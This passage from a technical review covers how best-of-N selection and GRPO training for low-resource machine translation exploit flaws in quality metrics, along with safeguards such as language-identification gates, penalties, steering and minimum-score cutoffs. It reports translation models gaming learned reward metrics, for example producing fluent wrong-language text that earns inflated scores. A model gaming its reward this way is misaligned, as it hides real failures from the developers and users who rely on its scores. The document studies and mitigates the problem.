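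The team did count wrong-language output in one setting, a human evaluation of video-game translations. The rate was 0.24% for the largest model, compared with 0.38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.58% for GPT-5.5 and 2.81% for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. These rates are far below the 92% that Liu and colleagues produced, although heavy sampling could still raise them.

Tencent's team evaluates the models mainly with TransRubric, its prompted judge, and argues that neural metrics are poor at distinguishing strong systems. But a translator can also be trained on a prompted judge's scores, as Shy-hunyuan-MT, an earlier Hunyuan system, was.

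### What carries over to selection

If a metric scores a fluent Korean sentence above every Chinese candidate, best-of-N will select it and GRPO will reinforce it. A training experiment can therefore reveal metric errors that also affect best-of-N. The failure rates in training do not apply to best-of-N, however, because training searches much further for high-scoring outputs.

Liu and colleagues' original model produced output in the wrong language 7.67% of the time. If its samples were in the wrong language at the same rate, best-of-8 selection could return wrong-language output at most 8 × 7.67%, or 61%, of the time, however bad the selector. GRPO also drew eight samples at a time, but each update changed the model that produced the next eight, and the wrong-language rate reached 92.43%.

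GRPO includes a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model, but it was too weak to prevent this. For a reward *R* and a penalty weight β, the best possible model under such an objective multiplies the original odds of output *a* over output *b* by

$$e^{(R_a-R_b)/\beta}$$

Liu and colleagues set β to 0.01. At the optimum, a reward difference of 0.1 would then multiply the odds in favor of the higher-scoring output by *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000. Selecting from 1,024 candidates, by contrast, can make an output at most 1,024 times as likely. The comparison is rough because GRPO rescales its rewards and training normally stops long before the optimum.

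The strangest failures are unlikely to matter for selection. An ordinary translation model almost never translates a news sentence as a hotel review or writes its translation twice to imitate a reference, so a selector would rarely have such a candidate to choose. Copied sources and fluent text in a neighbouring language are a greater concern because models already produce them. Training can also spread a fault to sentences and languages outside the training data, as happened with German and French in the mathematics experiment. Selection leaves the model unchanged, so replacing the selector removes the faults it introduced.

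The same difference affects repaired rewards. Liu and colleagues also sampled 32 translations per source, kept the one their repaired reward scored highest, and fine-tuned the model on the selected translations. This single round of selection achieved about 70% of GRPO's gain in spBLEU, but only 36% of its gains on xCOMET and MetricX. Some of GRPO's additional gain on the learned metrics may therefore be inflation.

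Even with a perfect language check, selection fails when no candidate is in the requested language. Training can make outputs in that language more common if the model already produces them occasionally. For translation into Swahili, the full method raised the share of output in the right language from 83% to nearly 100%.

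## Safeguards for selecting translations in low-resource languages

A second program can supply the information that most quality estimators lack. Zouhar and colleagues recommend running language identification (LID) on every hypothesis and giving a score of zero to any that is in an unexpected language. Such a rule is called a language gate. If *t* is the requested language, the gate replaces the estimator's score *Q*(*x*, *y*) with

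$$Q_t(x,y)=\begin{cases}Q(x,y) & \text{if LID labels } y \text{ as } t\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Zouhar and colleagues proposed giving a score of zero to any translation that a language identifier labels as the wrong language. They proposed this for averaging COMET scores over a test set and did not test it. They also advise a zero for empty translations, which contain no language to identify. The rule suits selection too, because every candidate labelled as the right language then outranks every other candidate. With MetricX, where 0 is the best score and 25 the worst, the rule has to assign 25 instead.

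### Weighting a score by the language check

Language identification (LID) programs usually return a probability as well as a label. Alastruey and colleagues multiplied each metric's score by the probability *p* that GlotLID gave to the requested language. If a translation in the wrong language is worth nothing and one in the right language has quality *q*, the expected quality is *pq*. The product is therefore a sensible score as long as *p* is accurate.

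The multiplication works only if zero is the worst score. Multiplying a raw MetricX error score by a tiny probability would make a wrong-language translation look almost perfect. Alastruey and colleagues therefore converted the error score *m* first:

$$m' = 1-\left(\frac{m}{25}\right)^{0.5}$$

The Korean translation that MetricX scored at 2.36 when the request was for Chinese becomes 0.69 on this scale. If the language check gives Chinese a probability of zero, its final score is zero. A mediocre Chinese translation with an error score of 9 becomes 0.40. Multiplying that by a probability of 0.98 gives 0.39, so the Chinese translation ranks well above the Korean one.

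The table shows the average correlation with human ratings over the 144 translation directions in Met-BOUQuET, before and after the adjustment.

| Metric | Compares the hypothesis with | Without language check | With language check |
|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi | Source | 0.349 | 0.399 |
| MetricX | Source | 0.370 | 0.419 |
| xCOMET | Source | 0.316 | 0.391 |
| BLASER 3 | Source | 0.474 | 0.523 |
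| MetricX | Source and reference | 0.481 | 0.505 |
| xCOMET | Source and reference | 0.450 | 0.478 |
| BLEURT | Reference | 0.486 | 0.481 |
| chrF++ | Reference | 0.414 | 0.404 |

Reference-free metrics gain the most from the language check. chrF++ already penalises most wrong-language output, so the check probably adds little to it except GlotLID's own mistakes. Between two high-resource languages, where wrong-language output is rare, the check lowered the best reference-free correlation from 0.619 to 0.615, a drop small enough to justify leaving it on everywhere.

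### A language penalty in real selection

A better correlation does not guarantee a better choice, but Kanojia and colleagues tested a language check in selection itself, on the WMT26 documents where their first selector had picked 154 wrong-language winners. For each document, they standardised the candidates' MetricX scores, with the sign reversed so that higher is better. They then subtracted a penalty from any candidate whose detected language was wrong:

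$$F(c) = \frac{x(c)-\mu}{\sigma} - \lambda\, p(c)$$

Here *x*(*c*) is the candidate's score, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over all candidates for that document, and *p*(*c*) is the LID program's confidence that the candidate is in the wrong language. In the Kazakh film dialogue, the fluent Russian candidate started at 0.82 and the best Kazakh one at 0.71. The Russian candidate had a *p*(*c*) of 1, so with λ set to 3 it fell to −2.18 and the Kazakh candidate ranked first.

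| Penalty weight λ | Winners flagged as wrong-language, out of 3,277 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 162 |
| 0.5 | 18 |
| 1 | 12 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 |

Even a weak penalty removed most of the faults, because the selected wrong-language translations had scored only slightly better than the best alternatives. The full penalty removed all of the faults and worsened the average MetricX error score by just 0.05. A variant that discarded wrong-language candidates also removed all of the faults.

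The same language identification program, py3langid, set the penalty and counted the remaining faults, so the count of zero rules out only faults that the program could detect. One reader spot-checked the output in three of the 16 language pairs. The program also confused Indonesian with Malay, so the penalty pushed correct Indonesian candidates down the ranking.

A penalty of three standard deviations may be too small for best-of-N with many candidates. A single outlier among *n* candidates can lie up to √(*n* − 1) standard deviations above the mean, which is 5 for 26 candidates and 32 for 1,024. If a thousand nonsensical Icelandic candidates average 0.30 on CometKiwi with a standard deviation of 0.05, a single Chinese candidate that scores 0.80 is about ten standard deviations above the mean and would still win after the penalty. A gate that discards the Chinese candidate outright avoids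 this problem.

### What language identification gets wrong

GlotLID is the usual choice for identifying small languages. Kargaran, Imani and colleagues (2023) trained it on 289 million sentences, mostly from Wikipedia, religious texts, collaborative translations, storybooks and news sites. The first version identified 1,665 languages, and later ones have more than 2,000 labels. It uses fastText, a simple, fast classifier that turns the character sequences in a text into vectors, averages them, and converts the average into a probability for each language. On translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, it beat four earlier programs by more than 12 points of F1. Its F1 for English was only 0.85, although one of the earlier programs scored 0.43.

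If a language identification program does not cover a language, it tends to label the text as a related language that it does cover, and a gate would then reject every correct translation. Covering more languages reduces that risk but adds more similar languages that the program can confuse. GlotLID's developers suggest adding the probabilities of related varieties together when the distinction does not matter. Doing this for Indonesian and Malay would stop the gate from rejecting Indonesian that was mislabelled as Malay, but the gate would also accept real Malay when the user wanted Indonesian.

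The language of short text is even harder to identify. Radoła, Crego and Yvon (2026), in *Improving Language Identification for Code-Switched Utterances with Integer Linear Programming*, found that GlotLID gave the correct language an average probability of 0.98 for whole sentences but only 0.31 for single words. GlotLID also labelled the informal English "i the same lady how u doing" as Norwegian. It is therefore risky to accept or reject headings, menu items and lines of dialogue individually based on this check. Names often belong to no particular language, so a line made up mostly of names could fail the check in every candidate, leaving the system with nothing to select.

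A strict confidence threshold makes these errors worse. Kargaran and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5 for GlotLID and similar programs, because far fewer texts received any label at 0.7.

Mixed-language text exposes a weakness in the averaging. Suppose that Icelandic words favour Icelandic over English by 10 points on fastText's internal scale, that English words do the reverse, and that all words count equally. In a text with a share *a* of Icelandic words, the average advantage for Icelandic is 10*a* − 10(1 − *a*), and its probability is

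$$P(\text{Icelandic}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(20a-10)}}$$

When a translation is 60% Icelandic, the probability is 0.88. At 70%, it is 0.98, the same as GlotLID's average for ordinary sentences. On these assumptions, a translation that is 30% English would pass a gate, and a probability weighting would barely lower its score.

### Looking for a second language

Kargaran, Yvon and Schütze (2024), in *MaskLID*, built a method that runs an existing LID program repeatedly on the same text:

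1. The program identifies the main language.
2. MaskLID removes every word for which that language is among the program's top few guesses.
3. If enough text remains, the program identifies the language of the remainder.

One example is a Turkish sentence that ends with the English words "falling in love at a coffee shop". The language identification (LID) program OpenLID ranked English only fifteenth for the full sentence, behind relatives of Turkish such as North Azerbaijani. When the Turkish words were removed, it identified English with 0.9999 confidence.

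MaskLID still failed to identify both languages in most mixed sentences. Used with GlotLID, it identified both correctly in 91 of 333 Turkish–English sentences, compared with 4 for GlotLID alone. The count rose from 9 to 43 out of 440 for Basque–Spanish, and from 0 to 22 out of 712 for Nepali–English. MaskLID cannot detect single borrowed words at its normal settings. It also mislabelled 31 of 508 purely English sentences as English plus another language, compared with 4 for GlotLID alone. Requiring slightly more leftover text before the second pass reduced these errors but also lowered the number of correctly identified Turkish–English sentences from 91 to 67.

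Radoła and colleagues traced much of the problem to the second step, in which GlotLID judges words one by one, a task it does badly. They trained a new LID program for 125 languages written in the Latin alphabet, using single words as well as sentences. They also replaced the word removal with an optimisation that assigns all the words to languages at once and penalises each extra language. The table shows the share of texts for which each method named exactly the right language or languages.

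| Method | Mixed text | Single-language text |
|---|---|---|
| GlotLID alone | 0% | 97% |
| GlotLID with MaskLID | 30% | 76% |
| New LID program with MaskLID | 39% | 94% |
| New LID program with optimisation | 54% | 88% |

These figures understate how useful the methods would be in a gate, which only has to detect that a translation contains something other than the requested language. However, the tests used social media posts and conversations by bilingual people, and nobody has measured how well the methods detect the mixtures that translation systems produce.

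The optimisation is also slow. Processing 80 sentences of 80 characters took about 25 seconds on a desktop computer, so checking 1,024 candidates of that length would take more than five minutes. The time grows with the number of languages considered, so a translation system could consider only the requested language, the source language and a few likely substitutes.

### How many faults a gate can afford to miss

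A missed fault matters more as the number of candidates *N* grows. If a share *f* of the samples has a fault that would win, and the gate catches a share *r* of those, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1-\bigl(1-f(1-r)\bigr)^N$$

For a fault in 1% of samples, this gives:

| Share of faults the gate catches | 64 candidates | 1,024 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | over 99.9% |
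| 50% | 27% | 99% |
| 90% | 6% | 64% |
| 99% | 0.6% | 10% |

A gate that catches 90% of the faults therefore lets a system sample about ten times as many translations at the same risk. The table overstates the risk for mixed-language output, since CometKiwi tends to score mixtures well below clean text in the wrong language, so a mixture that passes the gate will not always be selected.

False alarms usually do little harm by comparison. If the gate wrongly discards 12% of a thousand good candidates, 880 remain. But when a sentence contains names or vocabulary that make every correct translation look foreign, the gate can discard all of them.

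Some language pairs allow a much simpler check. Because Icelandic uses the Latin alphabet, a program can count the Chinese characters in a candidate translation without identifying any language. This check would miss English or Polish words in an Icelandic text, and it can also raise false alarms. Kanojia and colleagues abandoned a similar measure, the share of characters in the expected script, because it flagged untranslated names and Japanese text written entirely in Chinese characters.

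### When the mixture is what the user wants

Any of these checks could reject a correct translation if the readers mix languages themselves. Sheth and colleagues cite estimates that 43% of the world's people are bilingual and another 13% trilingual. In a 2022 WMT task, systems received each sentence in both Hindi and English and had to combine them into Hinglish, a mixture of the two languages common in Indian speech and social media.

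In *The University of Edinburgh's Submission to the WMT22 Code-Mixing Shared Task (MixMT)*, Kirefu, Iyer and colleagues (2022) tried to control the mixture by allowing their system to use only words from the English source or from the Hindi source converted to Latin letters. BLEU fell from 18.1 to 15.0 and chrF++ from 44.0 to 38.7. The rule would also have excluded almost 40% of the words in the human-approved Hinglish references, largely because Hinglish has no fixed spelling. For example, the Hindi word for "in" was *mein* in one reference but *main* in the automatic conversion.

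A gate for Hinglish would have to accept English and Hindi in Latin letters, including mixtures of the two, but it could still reject output entirely in English. Kirefu and colleagues used a rule of this kind to clean their training data, removing supposedly Hinglish sentences to which an LID program assigned a probability above 0.99 of being English. Nobody seems to have tried it for choosing among candidate translations. The system would also need information about what readers want, because the name of a single target language doesn't specify this.

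### String metrics as an alarm

Zouhar and colleagues also advise checking learned metrics against BLEU or chrF. This check worked in the Icelandic experiment because only the string metrics fell. It needs reference translations, so developers can use it to find settings that are unsafe for a language, but it cannot catch a bad translation of a new sentence that a user types in.

For most low-resource languages, character-based metrics are better than BLEU at flagging problems because they tolerate differences in word endings. *IndicTrans2* (2023), which presents translation models for 22 Indian languages, prefers chrF++ for this reason, and *Building Machine Translation Systems for the Next Thousand Languages* (2022) relies almost entirely on chrF. Character-based metrics also handle spelling variation better. BLEU counts *main* for *mein* as a complete miss, while a character metric gives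 credit for matching three of the four letters and one of the three letter pairs.

chrF still heavily penalizes a correct word that is spelled differently from the reference. Its scores also depend on the writing system, and for Chinese and Japanese it behaves much like BLEU. A score of 40 in one language can't be compared with a 40 in another, but a trend within one language can be informative. If a model's spelling differs from the reference at every value of *N*, the penalty stays roughly constant, so a fall in chrF++ must have another cause.

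A fall in chrF++ may have a harmless cause. String metrics also fell in the well-resourced language pairs, although human raters scored the selected Japanese translations higher. Tan and colleagues suggest that selection improved the meaning while moving the wording away from the reference. Stopping at the chrF++ peak might have lost some of that improvement. A fall in chrF++ is a more reliable warning when developers also track the *mixing rate*, the share of delivered translations that contain unrequested text in another language. If the mixing rate rises as chrF++ falls, the fault is probably real, but if only chrF++ changes, paraphrase is a more likely explanation.

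### Machine translations as references

Many small languages have no reference translations for the texts a developer cares about. Kanojia and colleagues instead used selected machine translations, called *pseudo-references*. To test them, they took 1,363 segments that also had human translations and ranked 30 translation systems by chrF against each kind of reference. They compared both rankings with a human ranking of the systems using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair of systems in the same order. Kendall's τ was 0.83 with the pseudo-references and 0.82 with the human translations.

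That strong result comes only from segments in language pairs with human references, which exclude Kazakh, Belarusian and Armenian. Over all 16 pairs, agreement was 0.63. Pseudo-references also favour the systems that supplied them. GPT-5.5 produced 23% of the pseudo-references and had the highest chrF score of any system, but human raters ranked it eighth.

The pseudo-references also have to pass a language check, because chrF would otherwise reward candidates in the wrong language. Consensus among candidates does not replace that check. Kanojia and colleagues chose among the top three candidates by using COMET to compare each with the other two, but this only reduced the number of wrong-language winners from 154 to 87. Several Russian candidates for one Kazakh document would have raised each other's scores.

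They also asked GPT-5.5 to edit the selected translations. Two early prompts left 21 and 24 documents in the wrong language. A third prompt, which named the target language and the neighbour it was most likely to be confused with, left 19, of which 18 were in Indonesian and probably false alarms. However, the model rewrote more than 98% of the documents to repair a fault in fewer than 5%, so it makes more sense to edit only flagged documents than to edit them all.

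A developer could similarly use a large model to write references for a few hundred test sentences, then use those references to find a safe number of candidates for a smaller model. Nobody has tested this, and it would work only in languages that the larger model writes well.

### Steering the translation model

The risk also falls if the model produces fewer faulty candidates in the first place. Goncharov, Kondusov and Zaytsev (2025), in *Language steering in latent space to mitigate unintended code-switching*, changed the model's internal vectors while it was writing. They first ran the same sentences in two languages through the model and found the direction *v* in which its vectors varied most. Since the meaning was the same in both languages, that direction should mainly reflect the language. During generation, they adjusted each vector *h* in the last two layers:

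$$\tilde h = h + s\,\bigl((h-\bar h)\cdot v\bigr)\,v$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average vector and *s* sets the strength. The adjustment multiplies the language part of the vector by 1 + *s*. Setting *s* to −1 removes that part, and setting it to −5 reverses it and makes it four times as large.

The researchers gave a 1-billion-parameter Llama model 500 texts that began in English and switched to another language halfway, then scored how much its continuations mixed languages, with zero meaning no mixing. Continuations of purely English texts scored 0.02.

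| Second language | Without steering | With the strongest reduction in mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Spanish | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| Russian | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| Hindi | 0.81 | 0.01 |

The reduction is large, but the method is far from ready for translation. The researchers steered only towards English and did not measure whether the text kept its meaning. A small change in the settings could turn fluent mixed text into endless repetition. For one model, the main direction between English and Hindi did not seem to represent language. Steering towards Icelandic is untested, and it can't teach a model Icelandic words, so a model pushed away from fluent Chinese might write more nonsense instead.

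If steering did work for translation, combining it with a gate would multiply their benefits. For example, if steering reduced the fault from 1% of samples to 0.1%, and the gate caught 90% of the remaining cases, one sample in 10,000 would have an undetected fault.

### What a gate leaves behind in Icelandic

For their sample passage about jails, Tan and colleagues published the translation selected from 1,024 candidates, which was almost entirely in Chinese. Any competent language identification (LID) program should reject it.

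A program that assigns one language to the whole text might well accept the winner among 256 candidates, which scored 0.41, because only about 15% of its characters are Chinese and the rest looks like Icelandic. A count of Chinese characters would catch it.

With both removed, the best-scoring published text left is the one selected from 64 candidates, at 0.36. It is nonsense, but it would probably pass a language check because its invented words use Icelandic letters and endings, and its single Polish word, *tylko*, is too short for MaskLID to find. The user still gets nothing useful, even though the gate has worked as intended.

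The system therefore also needs a minimum score, below which it returns no translation or passes the sentence to a stronger model. CometKiwi's scores for other languages suggest what that minimum might be. Zouhar and colleagues found that unrelated German sentences averaged 0.33 when scored as translations from English, while a real system's translations averaged 0.80. For Chinese, the figures were 0.34 and 0.79. On that scale, a translation scoring 0.36 is barely above the average for unrelated sentences, and a minimum of 0.5 would reject it.

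A single cutoff score would not work for every language, because estimators give professional translations into many small languages average scores below 0.5. A developer could instead score human translations into each language twice, once with their own sources and once with the sources shuffled, and set the cutoff between the two groups of scores. If the groups overlap heavily, the estimator does not reliably separate good translations from worthless ones in that language and should not be used to select them. Nobody appears to have tested this suggested calibration for selecting translations.

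Even a well-chosen limit will let some nonsense through, as CometKiwi's poor detection of catastrophic Icelandic translations at WMT25 suggests. Sampling many candidates makes this more likely.

Kanojia and colleagues used a relative limit. They considered a repair whenever the chosen translation was among the worst 5% for its language pair. Such a limit is easy to set, but it would not have helped with the small Icelandic models, because far more than 5% of their output may be unusable.

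### A procedure for choosing translations

No published experiment has tested all these safeguards together. A developer who wants to use best-of-N in a low-resource language could combine them in this order:

1. **Test the estimator on swapped languages.** Score good translations into the requested language, then good translations of the same sources into its likely substitutes, such as a larger neighbour or the model's strongest language. Add unrelated sentences in the requested language for comparison. Zouhar and colleagues used this test to expose COMET's weakness, but whether its results predict failures in selection is untested.

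2. **Test the language check.** Run it on human translations into the requested language, including short lines and lines with many names, and on the same text with passages replaced by another language. The published accuracy figures come from other kinds of text, so they are a poor substitute for this step.

3. **Gate every candidate before selecting.** Discard candidates in the wrong language outright, and add a character count if the likely substitute uses another script. Kanojia and colleagues tested a gate at this point with up to 26 candidates per document. Its performance with hundreds of samples from one model is untested.

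4. **Select the best remaining candidate, or refuse.** Apply a minimum score calibrated for the language. If no candidate passes, use a stronger model or tell the user that no reliable translation is available. This step is untested in low-resource selection.

5. **Plot chrF++ and the mixing rate against *N*.** Use a test set with references, start with one candidate and keep doubling. Measure the mixing rate with a different LID program from the one in the gate, since the gate's own program will find almost nothing. Tan and colleagues plotted chrF++ in this way but did not measure a mixing rate.

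6. **Stop when the curves diverge.** If the learned metrics keep rising while chrF++ falls and the mixing rate grows, return to the last value of *N* before the split. This stopping rule is untested. A fall in chrF++ alone is a reason to proceed to the next step early, not proof of damage.

7. **Have speakers of the language read a random sample.** Include some refused sentences, to check whether the limits are too strict. If the readers find no faults in *n* delivered translations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. A hundred clean translations therefore rule out a fault rate above roughly 3%, and it takes about 300 to rule out 1%.
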